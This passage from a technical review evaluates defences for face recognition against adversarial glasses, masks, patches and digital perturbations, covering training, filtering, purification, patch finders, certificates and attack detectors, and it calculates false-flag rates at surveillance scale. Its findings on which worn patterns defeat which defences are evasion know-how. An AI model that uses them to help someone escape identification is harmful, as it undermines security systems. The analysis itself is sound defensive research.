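Developers can save computation by covering parts of the training faces without searching for the most damaging pattern. A method called cutout blanks out random parts of each image, which encourages the model to use the rest. Developers can also draw ordinary face masks on training photographs, so the model learns to rely more on the eyes and forehead.

Training on faces with synthetic plain masks should help against the part of an attack that comes from covering the face. In the corridor trial by Zolfi and colleagues, a plain mask accounted for about a third of the optimised fabric mask's effect. The rest came from the printed pattern, which training on plain masks does not cover. The arXiv searches found no trial that measured how much training with synthetic masks helps against an adversarial mask.

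Attackers can also use random coverings. *RobFR* describes an attack that covers areas around facial features while computing the pattern, so that the pattern does not depend on one part of the face. This made the attack transfer better to unfamiliar models. A model that has learned to use the whole face may therefore still be vulnerable to this kind of pattern.

### Newer models and transformers

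Much of the recent work that Kilany and Mahfouz describe concerns models that link images with text. One method, Robust CLIP, adversarially trains the part of the model that processes images and leaves the text part unchanged, so that the model can still handle categories it was not trained on. The survey presents such methods as progress for face verification but gives no results for matching faces.

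The arXiv searches also found no adversarially trained transformer for face recognition. The closest recent evidence is the face-paint trial by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, in which two convolutional networks resisted the paint slightly better than the ordinary transformers did. The trial therefore gives no strong reason to expect that switching to a transformer would remove the need for defensive training.

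The same trial suggests that the choice of training pictures matters even without adversarial training. Three of its models shared a 50-layer design and were 99% accurate on unpainted faces. With the most effective paint, accuracy fell to 80.1% for the model trained on real photographs, and to 78.7% and 68.0% for the two trained on different sets of computer-generated faces. Developers who compare a defended model with an undefended one therefore need to train both on the same pictures, or they may mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the defence.

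### Would training on more attacks close the gap?

If a model trained on rectangles fails against masks, the obvious answer is to train it on masks as well. The best evidence for this approach is that training has already helped models resist patterns they had not seen. Training on rectangles made VGGFace much better at recognising people in adversarial glasses and made FaceNet much more resistant to masks. The models in *RobFR* also gained some protection against attacks with a different limit from the one used in training. On this view, training on a sufficiently varied set of attacks could make a model resist most of what people might wear.

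But the training did not reliably protect against unseen patterns. After training with the same rectangles, four of the five systems in *FACESEC* remained vulnerable to masks, and a developer could not have told from the training which four. Adding masks would probably help against similar masks, but it might not help against make-up, projected light or a new kind of pattern. Tong and colleagues did not test a model trained on several kinds of attack together.

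Training against more attack types also requires either more computation or fewer examples of each type. Running three seven-step attacks on every image would take about 22 times as much computation as ordinary training. Choosing one of the three at random for each image would reduce that to about eight times, but the model would train on each type only a third as often. It is also unclear how much more clean accuracy the model would lose.

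A person who knows which attacks the developers used in training can look for a pattern outside that set. This gives evaders an advantage against a live system, because developers have to finish training the model before the evader chooses what to wear. But with recorded footage, developers can train the model on a newly discovered mask pattern before police search the footage again.

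## Removing or covering the attacked part of the image

Developers can try to remove the attack from each image before computing an embedding, instead of training the recognition model to withstand it. Filters weaken faint changes, generative models redraw the face, and patch detectors find a worn pattern and cover it. Covering worked far better than filtering against adversarial glasses and masks in tests, but those tests used sharp photographs with digitally added patterns. Covering a mask in the image also does not reveal the face behind it.

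### Filtering out faint changes

A filter applies the same operation to the whole face image and outputs an image of the same size for the recognition model. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and shrinking an image then enlarging it has a similar effect. Compression discards fine detail to save space.

Suppose every pixel in a row has brightness 100, and an attack changes the values to 102, 98, 102, 98 and so on. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives values between 99.3 and 100.7, so only a third of the change remains. If a printed stripe instead lowers the brightness of 30 adjacent pixels to 40, the same averaging changes only the two at the stripe's edges and leaves the other 28 at 40. Filters should therefore help more against faint digital changes than against anything people wear.

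Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, tested four filters on 400 pairs of face photographs, half of them showing the same person twice. The system judged all 400 pairs correctly before a white-box attack changed one photograph in each pair by little more than one brightness step out of 255 per pixel.

| Filter | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Accuracy under attack |
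|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.0% |
| JPEG compression | 99.5% | 59.3% |
| Blur | 99.0% | 55.5% |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.0% | 51.8% |
| Median filter (middle value of neighbouring pixels) | 99.8% | 50.8% |

Even with the best filter, the face recognition system still misclassified about four in ten pairs. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 49.5% of same-person pairs and 82.5% of different-person pairs, so most of the errors in the first row are impersonations.

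The attack also did not account for the filters, and Mahmoudifar warns that an attacker who accounts for them could reduce their benefit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this is fairly easy. Blur and JPEG compression barely change an image, so an attacker can treat them as having no effect when calculating which way to change each pixel and still get a roughly correct answer.

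Filtering an image does not remove a scarf or glasses, so it does not help the system recognise an honest person wearing them, but it usually does little harm. In examples from *TransFIRA+* (2026), light blur changed a face's recognisability score by less than 0.01, while moderate and heavy blur lowered it. A light filter might have the effect of a heavier one on a distant face that is already blurred.

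### Redrawing the face with a generative model

Purification takes the whole face image and outputs a new version drawn by a generative model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard method of this kind for images. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into natural-looking pictures. *Fragile by Design* (2025) sets out its two steps, which add random noise to the suspect image and then remove it:

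$$x_T=\sqrt{\alpha_T}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha_T}\,z,\qquad \hat{x}=D_\theta(x_T)$$

Here $x'$ is the suspect image, $z$ is random noise, and $\alpha_T$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model $D_\theta$ removes the noise to produce the purified image $\hat{x}$.

For example, with $\alpha_T=0.81$, the noisy version scales the image's pixel values by 0.9 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.44, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A faint adversarial change of 0.03 shrinks to 0.027, about a sixteenth of the noise, so the model will probably remove both. A dark stripe that changes the skin's pixel values by 1.0 still changes them by 0.9, about twice the noise, so the model will probably keep it as part of the picture. *IAP* (2025) likewise notes that earlier purifiers were optimised for small changes across the image, not for patches.

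Adding more noise could hide the stripe, but it would also hide more of the face. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) proposes varying the amount of noise across the image, because equal noise everywhere damages unattacked pixels and can itself cause wrong results, while weak noise doesn't remove the attack. According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), traces of the attack can also survive in the noisy image and reappear in the purified one.

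Purification doesn't usually recover the original picture either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that most of the affected areas had become smooth, while far fewer had returned to their original state. Smoothing can remove small details that distinguish one person from another, so a purified face can look natural and still give a lower similarity score.

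Purification would probably leave an honest person's scarf in the picture, since diffusion models learn from ordinary photographs that include scarves. With strong noise, the model might change the shape of someone's glasses or of the eyes behind them. People who want to avoid recognition are also adapting to this defence. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) presents a method intended to alter faces in ways that survive purification.

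### Finding a patch and covering it

Patch localisation uses a detector to mark suspicious pixels in the face image. The software then covers the marked area with a flat colour or fills it in from its surroundings before the recognition model processes the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Jedi, a method that looks for regions with high entropy, meaning an unusually varied mix of pixel values. On collections of general images, Jedi found 90% of adversarial patches on average. Local gradient smoothing, which looks for abrupt changes in brightness and smooths them, found 75%.

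A patterned scarf also has a varied mix of pixel values, so a detector like this might cover it. This would do an honest wearer little harm, because the scarf already hides the skin beneath. Clear glasses are a bigger problem because, if the detector marks the lenses as well as the frames, the software hides the eyes, which the recognition model could have used.

Face masks are also larger than the patches many of these methods are designed for. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a method for general images, does not require the patch's size in advance, but assumes the patch is much smaller than the image.

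### RADAP, a patch finder for faces

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence of this kind for face recognition. It first trains the recognition model with a form of cutout that blanks out irregular blobs of each face. It then creates adversarial patterns inside similar blobs and uses them to train a second network, a segmenter, to mark the altered pixels. This training penalises errors at the edge of a pattern more heavily.

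Because the segmenter is also a neural network, an attacker who knows it can design a pattern that it fails to mark. Liu and colleagues therefore added a step called split and fill, which divides the 112 by 112 pixel image into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the software covers the whole square, and otherwise it uncovers the whole square. It therefore covers a patch that fills a square even if the segmenter misses 90% of the patch. One drawback is that covering a thin pattern, such as a glasses frame, also covers a lot of the surrounding skin.

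The main test used photographs of 100 people from VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity pictures, in a closed-set system. Software drew patterns in five shapes on the faces. The segmenter had been trained only on irregular blobs, so the other four shapes were new to it. The table gives the percentage of faces that the system identified correctly. Where there are two figures, the first is for an attacker who ignored the defence and the second is for one who knew it.

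| Defence | Unaltered | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask | Rectangles | Irregular blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 5.5 |
| JPEG compression | 88.6 | 30.0 → 1.3 | 32.4 → 2.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 39.9 → 21.5 | 14.2 → 7.3 |
| Gradient smoothing | 87.6 | 47.3 → 18.1 | 60.8 → 25.1 | 13.4 → 0.0 | 54.9 → 28.5 | 22.4 → 9.5 |
| RADAP without split and fill | 94.0 | 91.4 → 16.5 | 92.6 → 71.9 | 87.5 → 4.6 | 92.1 → 61.4 | 78.9 → 26.4 |
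| RADAP with split and fill | 94.0 | 84.7 → 82.9 | 91.3 → 91.2 | 83.6 → 81.8 | 90.0 → 89.8 | 69.8 → 69.8 |

Compression was useless against the face mask, even when the attacker did not try to counter it. Without split and fill, RADAP did very well when attackers did not know how it worked, but identified fewer than 5% of the masked faces when they did. With split and fill, it was slightly less accurate against attackers who did not know the defence, but its accuracy stayed almost the same when they did. Three stronger attack methods that did not account for the defence changed the accuracy for glasses and masks by less than one percentage point.

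The figures for the informed attacker are uncertain for two reasons. First, the segmenter's final step either marks a pixel or leaves it unmarked, and gradients can't be calculated through such a sharp cut-off, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during the attack. Split and fill also has a cut-off, and the paper does not explain how the attack handled it. If the attack ignored that step, one that accounted for it might succeed more often. Second, the patterns could change each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range, whereas a printed pattern can replace it completely. Stronger patterns might do more damage or be easier to find.

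The comparison with the filters also favours RADAP, because its recognition model was trained on partly blank faces, while the filters seem to have run on an ordinary model, given their lower accuracy on unaltered faces. When Liu and colleagues combined split and fill with an ordinary recognition model, it identified 48.1% of people in adversarial glasses, barely more than the 47.3% for gradient smoothing. For face masks, it was still much better, at 51.4% compared with 13.4%.

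For a watchlist, the open-set results are more relevant. Liu and colleagues used the same segmenter with five recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of news photographs. They set each threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people produced a false match. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the system still matched, as a range across the five models.

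| Defence | Glasses | Face mask |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6.6–91.0% | 0.1–76.7% |
| Gradient smoothing | 29.4–97.1% | 50.4–92.9% |
| RADAP with split and fill | 73.1–97.7% | 66.6–93.2% |

The recognition model mattered at least as much as the defence. The highest figures all come from a transformer, on which gradient smoothing worked nearly as well as RADAP. RADAP's advantage was much larger on the three small models designed for phones. Liu and colleagues tested informed attackers only on the closed-set system, so it is unknown how well split and fill would protect a watchlist system against them.

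The threshold is also too lenient for a busy camera. With 100 people on the watchlist and 10,000 passers-by, it would produce about a thousand false matches. A stricter threshold would lower the shares in the table.

Covering barely changed RADAP's accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was 94.1% with the recognition model alone and 94.0% with the patch finder added. However, the paper gives no separate results for people in ordinary scarves or glasses, who are the most likely to trigger the patch finder by mistake. The photographs in *OODFace* (2024), which cover 30 kinds of image damage and change in appearance, could help to measure such mistakes. The study used them to test 19 recognition models and three commercial services.

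A single literature search in 2026 found successors to RADAP for general images but none designed for faces. This is weak evidence that none exists for faces.

### What covering cannot recover

Faint digital changes and worn objects differ in whether the original face is still in the picture. A faint change adds $\delta$ to the image $x$, so subtracting $\delta$ would restore the face exactly. For a worn object, Wang and colleagues write the attacked image as

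$$x^{adv}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot p$$

where $M$ is 1 wherever the object $p$ covers the face and 0 elsewhere. Under the object, $x$ is multiplied by zero. Even someone who knew the pattern $p$ exactly could not calculate the skin behind it.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving the system the exact position of each pattern. The ordinary recognition model then identified 64.2% of people in glasses and 62.0% of those in face masks, compared with 89.4% of unaltered faces. The model trained on partly blank faces identified 91.4% and 87.5%, compared with 94.1% of unaltered faces. Most of the ordinary model's loss therefore came from not being trained on covered faces, though such training did not remove all of it. RADAP had already nearly matched these figures without split and fill when the attacker was unaware of the defence, so a better patch finder could hardly have improved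 them.

The test involved only 100 people. A longer watchlist would include more people with similar eyes and foreheads, so the system would have to use the lower face more often to tell them apart.

A generative model can fill the gap with a realistic nose and mouth, but these are only estimates from the visible part of the face. If two people look the same above their masks, the model has no basis for giving them different noses and mouths. Copying the missing half from a watchlist portrait would be worse, because it would make every masked passer-by look more like the person in the portrait.

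Make-up and projected light hide less of the face. The camera still records its shape and some of its natural shading, so a defence could in principle recover part of what they hide.

### How a certificate against patches works

None of these defences comes with a proof, but *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides one for classifiers, which sort images into fixed classes. It covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the classifier on each version. The covers are large and numerous enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer for every version, the patch cannot be responsible for that answer, because the classifier also gave it for a version with the patch hidden.

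An attack usually makes the system's answers differ depending on which part of the image is covered, and a second round decides which answer to trust. Suppose a face image is a strip of six segments and a patch can hide any two neighbouring ones. Five covers, over segments 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, account for every possible patch position. Anna wears a patch on segments 3–4 that makes the system identify her as Ben.

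1. In the first round, the cover over 3–4 hides the whole patch and the answer is Anna. The cover over 2–3 hides half of it and the answer is Carl. The other three covers give Ben, the majority answer.
2. The software checks each minority answer by keeping its cover and adding the five covers in turn. For Carl, adding the cover over 3–4 removes the rest of the patch and changes the answer to Anna, so the software rejects Carl.
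3. For Anna, no part of the patch is visible to begin with. All five additional covers give Anna again, and the software accepts this answer.

The proof requires the classifier to identify Anna correctly in a picture without the patch under all 15 combinations of two covers. If it does, no pattern on any two neighbouring segments can change the result. Because one cover always hides the patch, a wrong answer can never be unanimous in the first round, and a wrong minority answer always fails the second. A right minority answer always passes the second round.

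This check needs a picture without a patch and the person's correct name, which developers have for a test collection but an operator lacks for a stranger walking past a camera. Xiang and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass the check, and do not guarantee a correct result for any particular new image. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that may already contain a patch, again with general pictures.

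### Why the certificates do not cover a masked face on a watchlist

On ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. For a 3% patch, *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) raised certified accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7% through better training. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of covers and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. Its proof still assumes a rectangular patch of known size, and the largest patches tested covered 3% of the image.

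The 2016 eyeglass frames covered about 6.5% of the image, but they stretched across the face, so a rectangle hiding them would have to be much larger than the frames. In the closed-set test by Liu and colleagues, identification accuracy with PatchCleanser was 63.2% against adversarial stickers, but only 5.2% against glasses and 0.4% against face masks.

Face masks are difficult for this defence partly because they cover so much of the face. If a patch can hide half the image at any height, one cover has to hide the top half and another the bottom half. Together they hide the whole face, so no classifier can identify the person under every combination of two covers. A developer could avoid this by assuming that masks hide only the lower face and always covering that part. But the proof would then not apply to attacks that use patterned glasses, and the system would have to recognise everybody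 by the upper half of the face. Make-up spread over much of the face causes the same problem as a large patch.

Watchlists are also difficult because they have no fixed classes. Double covering might still work if the software treated each comparison as a choice between match and no match. Under every pair of covers, a wanted person's score would have to stay above the threshold, and a stranger's below it for every entry on the list. Xiang and colleagues tested general pictures such as flowers and house numbers, so their results do not show how many faces could meet these conditions. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies a weaker guarantee, that the right class stays among the top few. That guarantee is closer to what an investigator needs from a ranked list of candidates, but it also assumes fixed classes.

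Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, claim the first certificate for open-set face recognition. It concerns small changes of limited total size and does not treat patches separately. They use a network whose embedding can never move further than the image does:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le\|\delta\|$$

In the earlier example, the wanted woman's clear frame gave the embedding (2, 2, 1), which has length 3 and lies about 27.3° from her watchlist entry. The threshold of 0.80 corresponds to about 36.9°, a difference of 9.6°. Her embedding has to move by at least 3 × sin 9.6°, or about 0.50, to cross the threshold, so any change to the image smaller than 0.50 leaves the match in place.

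A limit of 0.50 is very small for something a person wears. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.50, spread evenly over a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, alters each value by less than one brightness step out of 255. A printed patch that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 16. The embedding in this example is made up, but Paik and colleagues also found very small limits when they applied an existing training method to typical face recognition systems. They propose another training method that gives larger limits, and describe their implementation as a proof of concept.

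None of these certificates therefore covers a watchlist match against a patch, a face-sized mask or make-up.

### Why surveillance footage may give different results

In the RADAP test, software added each pattern to an already aligned face, so the pattern had crisp edges and nothing blurred or compressed it afterwards. A surveillance camera records the face and pattern together, so motion blur and compression mix the colours along the pattern's edge. If software enlarges a face from 30 pixels wide to 112, a one-pixel blurred border grows to nearly four pixels, and a segmenter trained on sharp edges may leave part of it uncovered.

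Compression can also cause the opposite mistake. It leaves blocky artefacts on ordinary faces, and a patch finder that looks for abrupt changes in brightness might cover those areas. An operator could measure how often this happens on everyday footage, without any attack.

Filters help less on footage that is already blurred and compressed. If a pattern worn to fool the system still works in that footage, it has survived the blurring and compression, so a filter of similar strength may have little effect on it while removing some of the remaining facial detail.

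Purification also has to deal with small faces. *Fragile by Design* describes a version for large pictures that works on squares of 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of its diffusion model. A face 30 pixels wide would have to be enlarged more than eightfold to fill one of these squares, and the model would generate most of the detail in the result. Covering half of such a face would leave 450 original pixels for recognition, compared with 6,272 in the photographs Liu and colleagues used.

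## Detecting attacked faces and deciding what to do with them

A system can also leave the image unchanged and use a separate detector to check the face for tampering. In a 2025 competition, the best-ranked detector missed only 0.19% of attacked photographs but flagged 3.47% of clean ones. On a busy street, that false-alarm rate would probably produce far more false flags than correct ones. Flagging a face also doesn't identify the person. A security gate can stay shut when a face looks suspicious, but a street surveillance system that discards the face lets the person evade recognition.

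### How detectors find digital changes

A detector of this kind is usually a second neural network. Developers train it on clean and attacked pictures, and it scores each new picture by how likely it is to have been attacked. The system flags pictures that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean pictures.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested such detectors at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In one track, teams had to detect attacked photographs, and in the other they had to recognise the people in them. For training, the organisers altered celebrity and news photographs with ten attack methods and gave them to the teams.

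The private test used good-quality photographs similar to visa pictures. It contained 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The organisers used a public ArcFace model as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the teams' own models, so the attacks were black-box and had to transfer.

The private test used four attack methods. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM both follow the surrogate's gradient. SI-FGSM calculates it on several rescaled versions of the picture, and PI-FGSM concentrates the changes in small areas. Grid occlusion draws black lines across the face, and bit manipulation changes the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible damage. Judging by their descriptions, grid occlusion and bit manipulation don't need a model. PI-FGSM was also among the training methods, so only three of the four were new to the teams.

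| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pictures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 99.95% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 99.92% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 98.88% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 99.67% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 46.61% |

BioLab trained a small network to identify which of the ten attack methods had produced a picture, then added up the scores for all ten to decide whether there was an attack. Its two entries shared this design but differed in training length and threshold. The second entry missed slightly fewer attacks but flagged nearly five times as many clean pictures, although the AUCs were almost the same. An AUC above 99.9% is therefore a poor guide to how many false flags an operator would have to deal with.

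Team-Roma gave its network several versions of each picture, including compressed and grey ones. This may have helped it learn what clean pictures look like, but its AUC on grid occlusion was only 77.3%, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors scored above 93%. Grid occlusion was the hardest attack for these detectors and also the most relevant to a street camera, because black lines across a face are closer to something a person could wear than faint pixel noise is.

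### Recognising people under the same attacks

The recognition track ranked entries by

$$\text{robustness score}=(1-e)(1-a)$$

Here $e$ is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and $a$ is the attack success rate. A perfect system would score 1. Team-Roma won with an equal error rate of 25.93% and an attack success rate of 30.84%, for a score of 0.7407 × 0.6916 = 0.5123.

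The table shows each method's attack success rate, equal error rate on clean faces, and overall score. It leaves out a second entry from Gradient Ascent with very similar results.

| Measure | Team-Roma: blur | Gradient Ascent: image restoration | SaeidUCC: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on clean faces | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Evasion: grid occlusion | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
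| Evasion: bit manipulation | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Evasion: PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Evasion: SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation: PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation: SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
| Robustness score | 0.5123 | 0.4239 | 0.2393 |

Grid occlusion and bit manipulation defeated every entry more than half the time. Blur worked well against SI-FGSM, but restoring the image with a transformer worked better against PI-FGSM. Team-Roma started with a much more accurate recognition model, and the organisers didn't test that model without blur, so it is unclear how much of the winning score came from the blur.

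The adversarially trained entry resisted grid occlusion best, but its 39% error rate on clean faces makes this a weak advantage. The organisers suggest that the effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on its implementation. The adversarially trained models in *RobFR* were wrong on only about 11 to 15% of unaltered pairs, so 39% is not typical of the method.

Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that evasion was easier than impersonation for every team. Their figures support this for every entry except the adversarially trained one, where impersonation appears slightly easier.

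### Detecting patterned hats and glasses

Detectors of worn patterns look for a large local change rather than faint noise. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) proposes cutting each face image into nine pieces at random positions. The software enlarges each piece, and a network estimates whether it contains part of an attack. The system rejects the face if any piece is suspicious.

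The cuts make evasion harder because the attacker has to fool the detector on every piece that contains the pattern. If the pattern covers three pieces and the attacker has an independent 80% chance of success on each, the chance of succeeding on all three is about 51%. Random cuts also prevent the attacker from preparing for particular pieces. But an ordinary face has nine chances of triggering a false flag.

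Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 526 people, with either adversarial glasses or a forehead pattern representing a hat added digitally. The table shows the share of attacks the detectors missed. Each range covers both patterns and, in the first two rows, several network designs.

| What the attacker knows | Detector examines whole image | Nine equal pieces | Nine random pieces |
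|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition model only | 0–0.19% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the detection strategy | 3.30–46.58% | 0–0.10% | 0–3.80% |
| Also the detector itself | 99.14–100% | 68.63–95.25% | 36.50–59.13% |

All three detectors were nearly perfect when the attacker didn't know about them. When the attacker had a copy of the detector, the random-piece version still missed 59.13% of hats and 36.50% of glasses. These figures may be too favourable, because the attacks balance fooling the recognition model against fooling the detector, and the test with full knowledge gave little weight to fooling the detector. In a separate test where the attacker knew only the strategy, increasing that weight a hundredfold raised the share of missed glasses from 0.57% to 9.13%.

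After training on patterns inside random polygons, the detector found all the hats and glasses, although these shapes were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 4.37% of clean pictures in one collection and 0.20% in another, so its false-positive rate depended strongly on the photographs. The random cuts may also give the same face different results on different runs. One version wrongly flagged 0.57% of clean pictures in one test and 1.33% in another, apparently using the same pictures.

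In video, the system could make new cuts in every frame, which would give it more chances to catch an evader but also to flag other people by mistake. At a false-flag rate of 1.33% per frame, ten independent frames would produce at least one false flag for 12.5% of those people. Xie and colleagues tested only still images and didn't report results for people in ordinary hats or glasses, so it is unclear whether the detector learned to find adversarial patterns or anything that software had drawn on a face.

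### Masks and disguises at a distance

Presentation attack detection relies on the traces that fake faces leave in an image. Printed paper can distort skin colours, a screen can produce wavy interference patterns, and a flat picture lacks the depth of a face. Some methods look for the tiny colour changes that a pulse causes in skin. These signs are easiest to find in a sharp image taken at close range.

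Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. The algorithms work on ordinary pictures and video, without special sensors, and NIST says the test included nine types of attack. ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program* reports that all 82 algorithms took part in the impersonation task but only 27 in the evasion task, which is more relevant to a watchlist.

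Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, replayed video, flexible silicone masks and protective face masks, but for some other types of attack, every algorithm had a high error rate. Including protective masks matters for surveillance because people can wear the same mask with or without intending to interfere with the system's policy. Under the international standard that Ngan and colleagues cite, a presentation attack involves that intention, but software has only the image to work from.

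Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, collected the SuHiFiMask dataset to test detection at surveillance distance. They filmed 101 people with seven surveillance cameras in 40 places, including cafes, parking lots and security lanes. The attacks included 232 realistic masks and 200 posters, portraits and screens. People moved naturally, often turned away and sometimes blocked one another from view.

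Detectors trained on close-range data did little better than guessing on this footage. One network had an average error rate of 15.6% when researchers trained it on one close-range collection and tested it on another. On SuHiFiMask, its error rate rose to 45.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The other three networks compared had error rates of 42.8% to 44.5%.

Training on surveillance footage helped considerably. On people absent from the training data, the researchers' own network missed 11.09% of attacks and flagged 10.29% of real faces as attacks. New kinds of mask were harder to detect. When training included no headgear or head moulds, three of the four networks missed 41 to 43% of them, and the fourth missed 35% but flagged 21% of real faces.

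The dataset also contains an adversarial hat and the adversarial mask designed by Zolfi and colleagues, so it is one of the few that could be used to test whether presentation attack detection works against such patterns at a distance. But Fang, Liu and colleagues grouped the hat and mask with other attacks and gave no separate results.

The team then used the footage for a competition, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge*. The organisers split the data by image quality and kept the worst images for the test. The winning entry missed 5.07% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.38% of real faces as attacks, while the runner-up missed 9.20% of attacks but flagged only 1.91% of real faces. The average of these two error rates ranged from 4.73% to 12.00% across the nine ranked teams.

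These results are encouraging for such poor pictures, but the test used the same 101 people, scenes and types of attack as the training data. A police camera films people who weren't in the training data, and a new mask could be as difficult for a detector as the headgear was. The competition also counted individual pictures, so the results don't show how many people a detector would flag over a whole track.

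### One detector for physical and digital attacks

A mask and an altered file leave different traces, so an operator might need a separate detector for each. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) argues that a joint detector would be more efficient and better at handling attacks that combine the two. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) describes an entry in a 2025 competition that reached an average error rate of 2.10%. This rate is the mean of the share of attacks missed and the share of real faces flagged, so anywhere from 0 to 4.2% of real faces could have been flagged.

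Choosing training data is a particular problem for joint detection. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) criticises earlier collections for mixing datasets made for different attacks. A detector trained on such a mixture might learn to recognise the people or cameras in each dataset instead of the attacks. A newer collection, UniAttackData, reduces this risk by including every type of attack for each of its 1,800 people.

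*DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-step detector on this collection. The detector first classifies a face as real, physically attacked or digitally attacked. It then identifies the type of attack, distinguishing printed photographs from replayed video, or forgeries such as face swaps from adversarial changes, and uses the result to adjust how the main network processes the image. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier detectors that combine images with text.

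The physical categories in this design do not include patterned masks, make-up or projected light. To get more training examples, the researchers altered real faces to resemble prints, screens and forgeries, but they found no reliable way to imitate adversarial attacks. About 94% of the 28,706 images in UniAttackData are attacks, whereas almost nobody who walks past a street camera is attempting one. The dataset is therefore much better suited to measuring missed attacks than false alarms.

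Developers have also tried to combine attack detection with face matching. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes an earlier model that used the same features for both tasks and performed poorly. Matching has to ignore differences in skin texture and lighting between two pictures of the same person, while detection may depend on them. A later version used local details from the network's middle layers for detection and the final output for matching.

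### How many honest people a detector would flag

Suppose cameras film 3 million passers-by, none of whom is attacking the system, and a detector examines one image of each. BioLab's false-positive rate of 3.47% would produce about 104,000 false flags. Team-Roma's rate of 0.43% would produce 12,900, but its detector missed 8.7% of attacks in the competition. These false-flag counts are calculated, not measured on a street.

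The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If $r$ is the share of faces under attack, $m$ the share of attacks missed and $f$ the share of clean faces flagged, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m)+(1-r)f}$$

The published scores imply that the competition had about two clean pictures for every attacked one, so about 94% of BioLab's flags were correct. If one in 10,000 of the 3 million passers-by carried out an attack, BioLab's detector would flag 299 of the 300 attackers and about 104,000 other people, so only one flag in 350 would be correct. With Team-Roma's detector, about one flag in 48 would be correct.

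Applying these rates to street video is only illustrative. The competition used sharp portraits with digital changes, which passers-by cannot make. Blur and compression could hide the traces of an attack or resemble them, so the error rates could be higher or lower on street video. A street camera also records many frames of each person. If one flagged frame out of 80 independent frames were enough to flag a person, even a rate of 0.43% per frame would flag 29% of people. Operators could require several flags per track, but this would not help people who wear something that the detector flags in every frame.

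The best false-flag rates on real surveillance footage lead to similar numbers. The winning entry in the SuHiFiMask competition had a rate of 4.38%, which would produce about 131,000 false flags in 3 million images of real faces. The runner-up's rate of 1.91% would produce about 57,000. Some versions of the random-piece detector flagged none of 526 clean pictures, but the test was so small that the true rate could still be about 0.57%, which would wrongly flag 17,000 people in 3 million.

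Detectors of digital changes may be more useful for checking watchlist pictures, which are often closer to the portraits in the competition and far fewer in number. With 10,000 portraits, a rate of 3.47% would produce 347 false flags, and 0.43% would produce 43. Staff could look at each flagged picture and try to find another one of the person before enrolment.

### Why discarding a flagged face helps an evader

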